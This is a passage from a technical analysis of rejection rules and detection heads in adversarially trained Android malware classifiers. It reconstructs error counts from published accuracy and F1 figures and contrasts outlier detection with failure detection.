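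- Statistical error comes from using a finite test set, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test inputs.
- A residual term covers incomplete training and distribution shift.

They define ranking error at coverage c as how much lower f's expected accuracy is on the inputs the system accepts than on the same-sized set of inputs that f is most likely to get right. It is therefore zero for a perfect ordering and never negative.

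Their theorem bounds the gap by the sum of the five terms, but the inequality can fail with the terms as they define them. Suppose every app has a 30% chance of being malicious whatever its features, and f labels all apps malicious. At 30% coverage, the bound is 100% and the actual accuracy is 30%, so the gap is 70 points. The Bayes term is 30 points and the ranking term is zero. The approximation term is also zero, because it measures the difference between the probability that f is right and the probability that the app is malicious, and these are equal whenever f outputs "malicious". With unlimited test data, perfect training and no shift, the other two terms are also zero, so the five terms add up to 30 points, 40 less than the gap.

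For expected accuracy, the gap to the bound always equals the ranking error plus the distance from the bound to the best accuracy that any ordering could reach with this f. In the example with 100 uncertain apps and 900 more certain ones, the bound at 90% coverage is 100%, the best reachable accuracy is 95.0%, and random rejection gives 92.5%. The 7.5-point gap for random rejection therefore consists of 2.5 points of ranking error and 5 points that no score could recover. At a given coverage, the choice of detection head affects only the ranking error.

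Statistical error matters a lot when f makes few mistakes. On the Drebin test set, a random head at @5 would remove 3.9 errors on average. It would raise accuracy whenever it removed four or more, which would happen about half the time.

### Experiments on the gap

Rabanser and Papernot varied these sources of error one at a time. On CIFAR-100 they trained three image classifiers of increasing size and scored each prediction in four ways. The baseline was the classifier's own confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigned to any class. Temperature scaling adjusts those probabilities after training. Self-adaptive training changes the labels of uncertain images during training, and an ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the resulting gaps, shown here in percentage points averaged over all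 coverage levels:

| Network | Own confidence | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| WideResNet-50 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The choice of network made the largest difference. Switching from the small network to ResNet-18 cut the baseline gap by more than half, while the best change in scoring method cut it by about a quarter. Self-adaptive training and ensembles also change the classifier's labels, so better ranking may not explain all of their gains. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the sources of error interact and are hard to separate.

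They found a similar pattern in language models answering multiple-choice questions. Increasing Gemma 3 from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy on the MMLU question set from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the average gap from 10.7 to 8.2 points. For the smaller model, the gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter and 31.6 on the noisiest. They attribute this to Bayes noise, but they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the split may reflect difficulty as much as real ambiguity.

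Distribution shift also widened the gap. It grew with the strength of the blur, noise and other distortions applied to CIFAR-10 images, and a cancer detector had a larger gap on tissue images from a hospital system outside its training data.

To look for ranking error directly, they trained a small additional network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If this network predicts the mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence score misses useful information. On CIFAR-10, the extra network gained almost nothing over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, it gained a lot over plain and temperature-scaled confidence, but little over the other two methods.

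### Rescaling a score without reordering it

Calibration adjusts a classifier's scores to match observed frequencies. For example, a well-calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of the small network in the table, cutting the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy from 14.2 points to 0.8. However, the network's gap only fell from 8.6 to 8.5.

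A threshold uses only the order of the scores. If a designer replaces g(x) with any strictly increasing function of g(x), the validation examples stay in the same order. The top 5% are still the same examples, τ moves to the corresponding new value, and the system rejects the same inputs. Using such a function to turn a raw detector score into a well-calibrated probability of tampering would make the score easier to interpret without changing accuracy or F1 at any rejection rate.

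Temperature scaling is a slight exception when there are more than two classes. It divides all of the network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example in which one input has raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the first input has the higher confidence (0.576 against 0.512), but at T = 3 the second does (0.428 against 0.411). Such swaps evidently had little effect in the experiments above. They cannot happen with two classes, so temperature scaling would never change which apps a malware classifier rejects based on its own confidence.

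Merging scores can make matters worse. For example, histogram binning sorts scores into a few ranges and gives every input in a range the same value. If the threshold falls within a range, the system has to choose arbitrarily among the tied inputs.

### When a classifier's own confidence is enough

For one kind of score there is a theorem about the whole curve. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that reject inputs on which their own confidence is low. With two classes, they define confidence as

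½ log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it chose. Confidence is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.1 when p is 90%. The margin of a prediction is its confidence if the prediction is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A confidence threshold τ therefore rejects every input with a margin between −τ and τ. If F is the cumulative distribution of the margins, so that F(m) is the share of inputs with a margin of at most m, then

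selective accuracy = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

The theorem assumes that the distribution of margins is symmetric around its mean, which need not be zero, and that it is left-log-concave. This second property means that the logarithm of F is a concave function up to the mean. Normal and uniform distributions have it, as do some with two peaks, such as an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread. Under these assumptions, accuracy rises with the threshold if it is at least 50% at full coverage, and falls with the threshold otherwise. (At exactly 50% it stays level.)

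Suppose the margins are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier is right on 84.1% of inputs, and a threshold of 1 raises this to 95.6% at a coverage of 52%. If the mean is −0.5, the classifier is right on only 30.9% of inputs, and the same threshold lowers accuracy to 17.8%. Accuracy can fall like this within one group while rising on the whole dataset, as Jones and colleagues found with photographs of blond men.

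The proof starts from a continuous version of the accuracy condition. Let f(m) here stand for the density of margins at m. A small increase in τ removes a fraction of the remaining errors proportional to f(−τ)/F(−τ), and a fraction of the remaining correct predictions proportional to f(τ)/(1 − F(τ)). Accuracy rises when the first fraction is larger. If μ is the mean, symmetry makes the second fraction equal to f(2μ − τ)/F(2μ − τ), so both have the form f/F, taken at different points. Left-log-concavity means that f/F decreases up to the mean. When accuracy is at least 50%, μ is not negative, so the point for errors lies to the left of the point for correct predictions and has the larger ratio. (Thresholds below μ need a short extra step.)

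Jones and colleagues extend the result to some asymmetric distributions. If accuracy rises with the threshold for a symmetric distribution, it also rises when that distribution is skewed towards high margins. They do not determine which distributions make accuracy rise and then fall.

### Why the theorem does not cover a detection head

One could define a similar margin for a detection head by measuring how far each detector score lies below the maximum and making that distance negative for wrong predictions. The continuous accuracy condition would still hold, since it applies to any score. But there would be no reason to expect a symmetric distribution, and the score's connection to the classifier's mistakes depends on symmetry.

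If the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the odds that a prediction with confidence s is right are e^(2μs/σ²) to 1. If μ is positive, these odds grow with s, so more confident predictions are right more often. When the mean and standard deviation are both 1, the odds equal those implied by the classifier's probabilities. The theorem thus assumes a distribution in which higher confidence already goes with higher accuracy.

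A classifier's own confidence arguably fits this description, because its zero point is where the classifier assigns both labels equal probability. A detector score has no such link to f's labels. If f is 97% accurate and g's scores are unrelated to f's mistakes, accuracy stays at 97% at every threshold. If f classifies the flagged inputs more accurately than the rest, removing them lowers accuracy, as in Case C, which also starts at 97%. For a detection head, accuracy above 50% at full coverage therefore guarantees nothing about the curve.

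Even heads designed for selection may offer little advantage over the classifier's own scores. *Towards Better Selective Classification* examined methods that add a selection head or an "abstain" output, and attributed their good results to better training of the classifier itself. Selecting inputs by the classifier's own scores worked better than using the added head or output.

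## Detection scores that do not follow the classifier's mistakes

Li and colleagues tested four heads with quite different designs on unattacked apps, alongside their adversarially trained system, PAD-SMA. Accuracy and F1 both rose clearly with one of the four heads but hardly changed with the other three.

### What each head measures

Kernel density estimation (KDE) uses the activations of f's last hidden layer, the 200 numbers from which f computes its label. To build this head, the designer runs f on ordinary apps, without any adversarial examples, and stores each app's activations as a point. For a new app, the estimator adds up a contribution from every stored point, large for close points and almost zero for distant ones. A low total means few ordinary apps produced similar activations, so the new app gets a high detector score.

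DLA (dense-layer analysis) is a separate network that takes the activations of all of f's layers as input. Li and colleagues trained it to distinguish ordinary apps from adversarial ones, which they made with MaxMA. This attack runs three gradient-based searches on each malicious app and keeps the altered version with the highest loss. The DLA score therefore measures how closely f's activations resemble those that MaxMA produces.

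DNN+, designed by Grosse and colleagues, adds a third output class to "malicious" and "benign", so the label and the detector score come from the same hidden layers. Li and colleagues trained the network to assign MaxMA examples to this third class.

ICNN (input-convex neural network), the head that Li and colleagues trained on ordinary apps and noisy copies of them, uses nothing from the classifier f. Each layer receives the previous layer's output and the original features, and the weights on the previous layer's output cannot be negative. With suitable activation functions, this makes the score a convex function of the features, so if two apps score below the threshold τ, every point on the straight line between them does too.

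Li and colleagues chose a strongly convex g to make attacks easier to analyse, not because of f's mistakes. If f is also smooth enough, the quantity that an adaptive attacker tries to maximise can have a single peak, which let them prove how close a gradient search comes to the best attack.

### The experiment on unattacked apps

Li and colleagues randomly split each collection into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and used full rejection at @1, @5 and @10. Each cell below gives accuracy and then F1, in percent, on the remaining test apps.

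| Data | Head | No rejection | @1 | @5 | @10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | KDE | 99.18 / 96.45 | 99.19 / 96.45 | 99.15 / 96.33 | 99.17 / 96.43 |
| Drebin | DLA | 99.12 / 96.21 | 99.14 / 96.27 | 99.13 / 96.27 | 99.14 / 96.53 |
| Drebin | DNN+ | 99.17 / 96.42 | 99.37 / 97.20 | 99.43 / 97.44 | 99.54 / 97.93 |
| Drebin | ICNN | 99.18 / 96.45 | 99.21 / 96.58 | 99.21 / 96.58 | 99.14 / 96.58 |
| Malscan | KDE | 97.70 / 97.73 | 97.68 / 97.71 | 97.61 / 97.61 | 97.82 / 97.80 |
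| Malscan | DLA | 97.61 / 97.65 | 97.65 / 97.67 | 97.69 / 97.63 | 97.80 / 97.64 |
| Malscan | DNN+ | 97.67 / 97.68 | 97.81 / 97.81 | 98.37 / 98.38 | 98.58 / 98.56 |
| Malscan | ICNN | 97.70 / 97.73 | 97.68 / 97.73 | 97.64 / 97.74 | 97.70 / 97.83 |

KDE and ICNN do not change the undefended classifier, so their rows start from the same figures. The rows for DLA and DNN+ start from slightly different ones.

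Only DNN+ improves at every rejection step on both datasets. With ICNN on Drebin, rejecting a tenth of the apps slightly lowers accuracy but slightly raises F1.

### Rebuilding the counts

The percentages alone do not show which apps each head removed, but accuracy and F1 together are enough to work it out approximately. The Drebin test set has about 9,570 apps, of which 1,100 are malicious. If @10 rejects exactly 10% of them, n ≈ 8,610 apps remain. With accuracy A and F1 score F on those apps, the numbers of remaining errors and true positives are

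errors = (1 − A) × n

true positives = F × errors / (2 × (1 − F)).

The second line is the F1 formula solved for TP. For DNN+, A is 99.54% and F is 97.93%, which gives about 40 errors and 937 true positives. Without rejection, DNN+ had 79 errors and 1,063 true positives, so the head removed 39 errors and 126 true positives. The counts below are reconstructed in the same way and are not published figures.

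| Head at @10, Drebin | Errors removed | True positives removed | True negatives removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 7 of 78 (9%) | 95 of 1,060 (9%) | 855 (10%) |
| DLA | 10 of 84 (12%) | 35 of 1,065 (3%) | 912 (11%) |
| DNN+ | 39 of 79 (50%) | 126 of 1,063 (12%) | 792 (9%) |
| ICNN | 4 of 78 (5%) | 14 of 1,060 (1%) | 939 (11%) |

The error counts could be off by about one and the true-positive counts by about fifteen, because the published percentages are rounded to two decimals and the true rejection rate is not exactly 10%.

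DNN+ removes a share of the errors well above the 10% needed to raise accuracy and the 12% needed to raise F1, so both rise. KDE removes about a tenth of each group, as a random head would. ICNN removes a smaller share of the errors than of all apps, but an even smaller share of the true positives, so accuracy falls slightly and F1 rises, as in Case C of the worked example.

The ICNN figures contain one inconsistency. If exactly 5% and 10% of the test apps were rejected, about 1,014 true positives would remain at @5 and 1,046 at @10. The number cannot rise, because every app rejected at @5 is also rejected at @10. Tied scores could make the actual rejection rates differ from the nominal ones, or a figure could be misprinted. The conflict disappears if @5 rejected about 2% of the test apps, or if @10 rejected about 12.5%. ICNN would then have removed between 4 and 6 errors and between 1% and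 4% of the true positives at @10, so the pattern would be the same.

### How much of the movement is noise

A head that rejected 10% of the Drebin test apps at random would remove 7.8 of the 78 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 (the square root of 78 × 0.1 × 0.9). With 90% of the apps kept, each error changes accuracy by 0.012 percentage points, so random rejection would typically move accuracy up or down by about 0.03 points and F1 by about 0.14.

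KDE, DLA and ICNN each removed a number of errors within two standard deviations of what chance would give. Accuracy dropped with ICNN because the rejected apps included about four fewer errors than expected by chance. A head that rejected apps at random would fall at least that far short fairly often, so the drop is not evidence that ICNN tends to reject apps that f classifies correctly. DNN+ removed 39 errors where chance would give 8, a difference of more than eleven standard deviations, so chance does not explain its gain on this test set.

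The three thresholds are not independent tests, because every app rejected at @1 is rejected again at @5 and @10. A chance run of errors near the top of the ranking therefore affects the whole curve. Li and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, and a retrained detection head might rank the apps differently.

In general, if the test set contains E errors and a head removes a share s of them at rejection rate ρ, its lead over chance, in standard deviations, is

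(s − ρ) × √E / √(ρ(1 − ρ)).

On Drebin at @10, a head would have to remove about 17% of the errors to lead by two standard deviations. A head with a small real advantage, removing 12% of the errors, would reach that lead only if the test set contained 900 errors, which means about 110,000 apps at the undefended classifier's error rate. A nearly flat curve from a highly accurate classifier can therefore rule out a very useful head, but not a slightly useful one.

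Both heads gave their highest scores almost entirely to benign apps. Random rejection would remove about 106 true positives, give or take 9, but ICNN removed 14 and DLA removed 35, so chance does not explain the class mix of the rejected apps.

This preference for one class is enough to explain the few errors that ICNN removed. If ICNN flagged 11% of the apps that f labels benign and 1.3% of those that f labels malicious, regardless of whether f is right, it would remove four or five of the 40 missed malicious apps and at most one of the 38 false alarms. That is about five errors in all, compared with four in the reconstruction. ICNN's score depends on the class of the app, but the data show no further link to f's mistakes. The rise in F1 follows from the class preference, since nearly all of the rejections are true negatives.

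The same calculation for Malscan, where f makes about 107 errors on 4,640 test apps, divides the heads similarly. At @10, DNN+ removed about 45% of the errors and 11% of the true positives. KDE removed about 15% and 12%, and ICNN 10% and 6%. DLA is a borderline case. It removed 17% of the errors, about two and a half standard deviations above chance, but also 18% of the true positives, so F1 did not change. More than four fifths of the apps it rejected on Malscan were malware that f had classified correctly, whereas on Drebin nearly all were benign. A head's design alone therefore does not determine which class it flags more often.

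### Whether "in-distribution" explains the flat curves

Li and colleagues attribute the flat curves to two things: DLA and ICNN learned to recognise ordinary apps confidently, and the apps they reject are still in-distribution. This is true, but it can't fully explain the curves. Every app in the test set is ordinary, including the 78 that f gets wrong, and DNN+ removed half of the errors while also rejecting only ordinary apps. Chow's rule, too, works entirely on inputs from the distribution that the classifier learned.

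The curves can be flat only if f is wrong about as often on the flagged apps as on the others. In the reconstruction, f mislabelled about 0.7% of the apps rejected by KDE, 1.0% of those rejected by DLA and 0.4% of those rejected by ICNN, compared with 0.8% to 0.9% of all apps. Among the apps rejected by DNN+, the error rate was 4.1%.

Why DNN+ should differ is less clear. Its training examples can't be the reason by themselves, because DLA learned from adversarial apps made with the same attack. One plausible reason lies in the output layer. Suppose the detector score is the probability of the third class, and let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the network's raw outputs for "malicious", "benign" and "adversarial". The score is then

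e^z₃ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃).

For a given z₃, the score is higher when z₁ and z₂ are both low, meaning that neither ordinary label has much support. The score would therefore partly measure the classifier's lack of confidence. Li and colleagues did not include a curve for plain confidence, which would show whether the extra class adds anything beyond that.

DNN+ also did poorly against adversarial examples, which its detection head is meant to catch. When Li and colleagues attacked the malicious Drebin apps with MaxMA, ignoring the detection heads, accuracy was 29.64% with DNN+ and above 96% with each of the other three. A designer who chose a head by its curve on clean data would have picked DNN+.

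KDE can miss f's confident mistakes because it measures density in the last hidden layer, which f also uses to compute its label. A malicious app that f labels benign with high confidence must have activations on the benign side of the class boundary, quite possibly in the middle of the benign apps. The density there is high, so KDE gives the app a low detector score. Mistakes close to the boundary may fall in a sparser region, where KDE could detect them, but many unusual apps that f labels correctly also fall in sparse regions.

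### Outliers and mistakes call for different rules

The detection heads above show one case of a wider mismatch between outlier detection and failure detection. Failure detection, also called failure prediction or misclassification detection, means finding the inputs that a particular classifier gets wrong.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, compare the best possible rule for each task. For failures it is Chow's rule. For outliers, the best rule rejects x when

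p(x | in) / p(x | out) ≤ (1 − π) / π,

where p(x | in) and p(x | out) are the densities of normal inputs and outliers at x, and π is the share of inputs that are normal. The class labels do not appear in this formula. An input can have a low density ratio and an obvious label, or a high density ratio and a label that is close to a coin toss.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two classes on a line. Suppose the classes are equally common and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the benign class with mean −2 and the malicious class with mean 2. The best classifier puts its boundary at 0 and is right 97.7% of the time. If half of all inputs are expected to be outliers, spread evenly between −10 and 10, the best outlier rule rejects inputs below −3.66 or above 3.66. Chow's rule, with a rejection cost of 0.2, rejects inputs between −0.35 and 0.35.

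The two regions do not overlap. On normal inputs, the outlier rule rejects 4.8% and lowers accuracy slightly, to 97.6%, because the classifier is almost never wrong that far from the boundary. Chow's rule rejects 4.0% and raises accuracy to 99.0%. Both rules are optimal for their own task, so a better outlier detector would not prevent the outlier rule's drop in accuracy.

The regions can overlap when the classes lie further apart. With classes at −3 and 3, the gap between them also becomes sparse, so the outlier rule rejects the middle as well as the ends. Zhu and colleagues use this kind of overlap to explain why the classifier's own confidence is a good baseline for both tasks. The confidence score still misses outliers at the far ends, where the classifier is very confident.

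### Experiments with image classifiers

Zhu and colleagues also tested scores from the outlier literature on failure detection. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 50%. The figures below are for a 110-layer network.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 90.1% | 84.9% |
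| Highest raw output (MLogit) | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| Energy, which combines all the raw outputs | 84.7% | 76.8% |
| ReAct | 79.9% | 74.9% |
| ODIN | 79.5% | 69.0% |

All of these scores can be applied to a finished classifier, so the differences come from how they order the inputs, not from better or worse labels. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the methods helped detect outliers. Not every method did harm. Outlier exposure, which uses example outliers during training, scored 90.0% on CIFAR-10, about level with the baseline.

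Better calibration does not prevent the problem. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that training methods meant to improve calibration often made correct and wrong predictions harder to separate. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, lowered the same measure from 90.8% to 81.9% on CIFAR-10.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, trace part of the confusion to how researchers test these scores. Researchers often present outlier detection as a way to prevent classifier errors, but then evaluate the score on how well it separates inliers from outliers. The score therefore gets credit for keeping an ordinary input that the classifier gets wrong, and for rejecting a shifted input that the classifier gets right.

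They compared scores from several research fields by the error rate on accepted inputs, averaged over all coverage levels. One was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from the nearest class centre, allowing for the spread of the features. With a vision transformer (a type of image classifier), the distance did worse than the highest class probability on all six ordinary test sets. Its average error rate was 2.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.4% for the probability, and 18.8% on photographs from wildlife cameras, compared with 8.6%.

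The distance did better than the probability on inputs from some, but not all, classes missing from the training data. When Jaeger and colleagues held out some of the digits in a collection of house numbers, the average error rate was 12.4% with the distance and 14.7% with the probability. No classifier can label such inputs correctly, so finding outliers and finding failures are the same task for them. The advantage vanished when the images were blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted but their labels stayed the same.

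Rounding affects many such comparisons, because computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which is too coarse to distinguish values very close to 1. In their study, it affected 82% of the transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10 and created ties among inputs that should have had different ranks. The average error rate for the highest class probability was 0.35% with 32 bits and 0.095% with 64. The Mahalanobis distance had a rate of 0.148%, which is better than the 32-bit result but worse than the 64-bit one. Some reported advantages of outlier scores over plain confidence may therefore be partly due to rounding.

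*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly concluded that neither outlier detection nor calibration is a reliable proxy for finding misclassified images. It compared scores across many scan types and resolutions, keeping the classifier fixed where possible. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), which studies systems that combine several types of input, cites recent studies with the same finding and argues for methods built specifically to detect failures.

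Changing how a classifier is trained can also improve outlier detection while making the classifier's mistakes harder to detect. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix slightly improved accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as outliers, but the network's confidence separated right from wrong predictions on CIFAR-100 images less well. They also found that adding an outlier score to the classifier's confidence helped when the outliers were very unlike the training images, but made little difference when they were similar.

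### When the score does not identify outliers either

The outlier scores discussed so far did detect outliers, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores derived from a classifier often fail to. Training rewards a classifier for learning features that separate its own classes, and these may not be the features that distinguish other inputs from those classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than an image from the trained classes only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, because dogs and cats produced overlapping features.

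Irrelevant features also make detection worse. Restricting the distance to the directions that best separated ordinary images from a given set of outliers raised the same measure by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, and a designer does not know in advance which outliers will arrive. KDE has this problem because it measures distance in f's last hidden layer without distinguishing relevant differences from irrelevant ones. Its score can be high because of variation unrelated to either tampering or f's label.

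These criticisms apply less directly to ICNN, DLA and DNN+, because their training includes artificial outliers. Their detection performance depends instead on how well the noise or attack chosen for training represents the inputs they receive in use. In the PAD experiments, Li and colleagues found that attacks making small changes could evade both f and ICNN, which had been trained on heavily altered copies.

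### A detector applied to real particle collisions

Tests on clean data normally use more examples from the same source as the training data. In a particle physics study, *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) instead trained detectors on simulated collisions and applied them to real ones. The classifier distinguishes jets (sprays of particles) produced by pairs of top quarks from those produced by pairs of W bosons. To make adversarial examples, the researchers altered simulated events in ways that changed the classifier's answer but barely changed the distribution of each feature or the correlations between features.

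The real events came from the CMS experiment at CERN in 2012, and none had been used in training. At strict thresholds, the detectors discarded about 20% of clean events. The average was nearly the same for real and simulated events, but the results for real events varied more from one trained detector to another.

Bechtle and colleagues then asked whether the detectors flagged clean simulated events at random. They trained ten detectors and counted how many of them flagged each event. If every event had the same probability p of being flagged by each detector, the expected number flagged by exactly k of the ten would be

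N × C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where N is the number of events and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k detectors out of ten. Significantly more events than this were flagged by two, three or four detectors. Bechtle and colleagues take it as a sign that some clean events share properties with adversarial ones.

The excess shows that the flags depend on the event and not just on the random start of training. But any detector that ranks events consistently would produce an excess, whatever the ranking is based on, because it would always be more likely to flag some events than others. The excess is also not evidence about accuracy, because Bechtle and colleagues measured how often the detectors flagged clean events, but not whether the classifier mislabelled the flagged ones more often than the rest. That comparison would need simulated collisions, since the true labels of individual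 real collisions are unknown.

Their two-dimensional toy example suggests why the flagged events need not be mistakes. "Signal" points form a central cluster, and "background" points form a ring around it. The attack moves background points inwards until the classifier calls them signal, so the successful adversarial points end up among genuine signal points that the classifier labels correctly. The detector caught 56.8% of the adversarial points and flagged 21.2% of the clean ones. To catch more of the adversarial points in the cluster, it would have to flag more of the genuine signal there, which would withhold correct labels.

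## Adversarial training that raises the score of one class

Rejecting a tenth of the Drebin apps raised PAD-SMA's accuracy by half a point but lowered its F1 by almost eleven points. PAD-SMA has the same network design as the ICNN system, whose F1 hardly changed, but the two were trained differently. For PAD-SMA, Li and colleagues trained f and g together on malware altered to defeat both.

### What f and g learn from

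Adversarial training in malware detection has long altered only the malware. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) gave networks extra training on 20, 100 or 250 altered malicious apps, labelled malicious and mixed with benign ones. PAD-SMA also alters only the malware, and trains its detection head the same way.

Let x be the features of an ordinary app, y its true label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign), and x′ an altered version of a malicious app. Training minimises the average of

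F(x, y) + G(x) + β₁F(x′, 1) + β₂G(x′).

F and G are the losses of f and g. The terms in x are small when f labels ordinary apps correctly and g gives them low scores. The terms in x′, which exist only for malicious apps, are small when f still outputs "malicious" for the altered app and g gives it a high score. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much the altered apps count. Li and colleagues used β₂ = 1 for both collections and set β₁ to 0.1 for Drebin and 0.01 for Malscan.

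For each malicious app, training searches for an altered version with a high loss under f and a low score from g. These versions change as the two networks improve, so g keeps learning from the alterations it still misses.

The head also learns from noisy copies of both classes, but every altered app started as malware and keeps many of its original features, because its malicious behaviour depends on them. To tell altered apps from ordinary ones, g can use signs of alteration, as its designers intended, or features typical of malware. Using malware features also raises the score of ordinary malware, which should be low. On Drebin this adds little error overall, because fewer than 12% of the ordinary apps are malicious.

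### A model with two features

A toy example makes the effect visible. Suppose that apps have only two features. Feature m is 1 for every malicious app and 0 for every benign one. Feature a is 1 for every altered app, but also for half of the ordinary apps in each class. The training set has 800 benign apps, 100 malicious apps and one altered copy of each malicious app. If g is linear and least squares fits it to a target of 1 for altered apps and 0 for ordinary ones, the result is

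g = −1/19 + (9/19)m + (2/19)a.

| App | m | a | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Ordinary benign | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary malware | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary malware | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Altered malware | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

The malware feature gets more than four times as much weight as the sign of alteration. Every ordinary malicious app scores higher than every benign one, so a threshold that rejects 90 of the 900 ordinary apps rejects only malware.

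A more flexible head could learn that only the combination of m and a is suspicious. It would give a score of 0 to malware without a and 0.67 to malware with a. Half of the ordinary malware would still outscore all the benign apps, because nothing distinguishes that half from altered malware.

If the training set also includes an altered copy of each benign app, the fit becomes g = (2/3)a. g then no longer depends on the malware feature, and it flags the same share of each class.

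The weight on m depends on how clearly a marks an alteration. If no ordinary app had feature a, it would identify altered apps perfectly and m would get no weight. This may be why DLA did not learn to treat malware as adversarial on Drebin, where it removed only 3% of the true positives at @10. Its adversarial examples also came only from malware, but they were generated by a fixed attack on the undefended classifier, which Li and colleagues describe as changing apps to a large extent. PAD-SMA's training favours alterations that g has trouble detecting, which makes the malware features the more reliable clue.

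### The apps that PAD-SMA rejects on Drebin

Adversarial training changed f before g rejected anything. On the Drebin test set, PAD-SMA's classifier misses 27 of the 1,100 malicious apps and raises 200 false alarms, while the undefended classifier misses 40 and raises 38. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) had also reported fewer misses but more false alarms. It attributes this to the fact that altered malware can come to resemble benign apps, so a classifier that learns to label it malicious also mislabels some real benign apps. Li and colleagues likewise attribute the false alarms to altering only malware, and add that class imbalance makes the problem worse.

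The table gives the published accuracy and F1 at each rejection rate, and counts reconstructed from them as for the other heads. The counts should be right to within a few apps.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Errors removed | True positives removed | True negatives removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 97.63% | 90.43% | 0 of 227 | 0 of 1,073 | 0 of 8,268 |
| @1 | 97.79% | 90.82% | 18 (8%) | 38 (4%) | 40 (0.5%) |
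| @5 | 97.99% | 88.61% | 44 (19%) | 362 (34%) | 72 (0.9%) |
| @10 | 98.14% | 79.54% | 67 (29%) | 762 (71%) | 128 (1.5%) |

At @10 the system rejects 10% of the apps, which removes 29% of the errors and 71% of the true positives, so accuracy rises and F1 falls. At @1 both rise. The apps in the top 1% of scores are a mixed group, and f misclassifies nearly a fifth of them. Malware that f labels correctly makes up roughly 85% of the apps rejected between @1 and @5, and roughly the same share between @5 and @10.

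Overall, the system rejects about 70% of the malicious apps and about 2% of the benign ones at @10. Li and colleagues suggested that adversarial training pushes g to give unaltered malware higher scores than benign apps. The counts support the claim about scores, but they don't establish that adversarial training is the cause.

The head removes 67 errors, whereas random removal would catch about 23. This may be because it tends to remove malware. Most of f's errors are false alarms, benign apps that f labels malicious, and g may well score them like malware too. At most 27 of the 67 removed errors can be missed malware, so at least 40 are false alarms. The head therefore removes at least 20% of the false alarms, compared with 1.5% of the benign apps that f labels correctly.

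The gain in accuracy is less meaningful than it seems, however, because rejection also cuts the share of malware from 11.5% to under 4%. A program that outputs "benign" for every app would be about 88.5% accurate on the full test set and about 96% accurate on the apps that remain. PAD-SMA's lead over that program therefore shrinks from nine points to about two.

### Does the remaining malware explain the drop?

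Li and colleagues also say that the remaining malware is more like benign software, so f misclassifies it and F1 falls. This part of their account fits the numbers less well.

After rejection, f still misses at most the original 27 malicious apps, but its miss rate can rise because less malware remains. About 311 true positives remain at @10. If all 27 missed apps also remain, f misses 27 of 338, or 8.0%, up from 2.5%. If g flagged missed malware as often as the rest of the malware, the rate would stay at 2.5%. The published figures are not enough to determine where in this range the actual rate falls.

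Even the top of the range would not account for the fall in F1. If f had labelled all the remaining malware correctly, F1 would have been at most 83.6%, still almost seven points below its starting value. Total errors fell from 227 to 160, and that change alone would have raised F1 to 93.1%. F1 fell because there were about 760 fewer true positives. Without any reduction in errors, that loss would have lowered F1 to 73.3%.

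Recall on the remaining apps is at least 92%. Precision falls from 84% to between 66% and 70%, because rejection removes most of the correct detections but few of the false alarms.

A high detector score is therefore evidence that a "malicious" label from this classifier is correct. Of the apps with that label that the system rejects at @10, between 92% and 95% are malware, so full rejection discards f's most reliable detections.

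The one-sided rule would keep them. At @10 it would withhold only the 128 correct "benign" labels and any of the 27 misses that g flags, and F1 would be between 90.4% and 91.5%. The one-sided rule defines PAD-SMA's output, so the drop to 79.54% reflects what g ranks highly, not how the system would perform in use.

### Why F1 barely moves on Malscan

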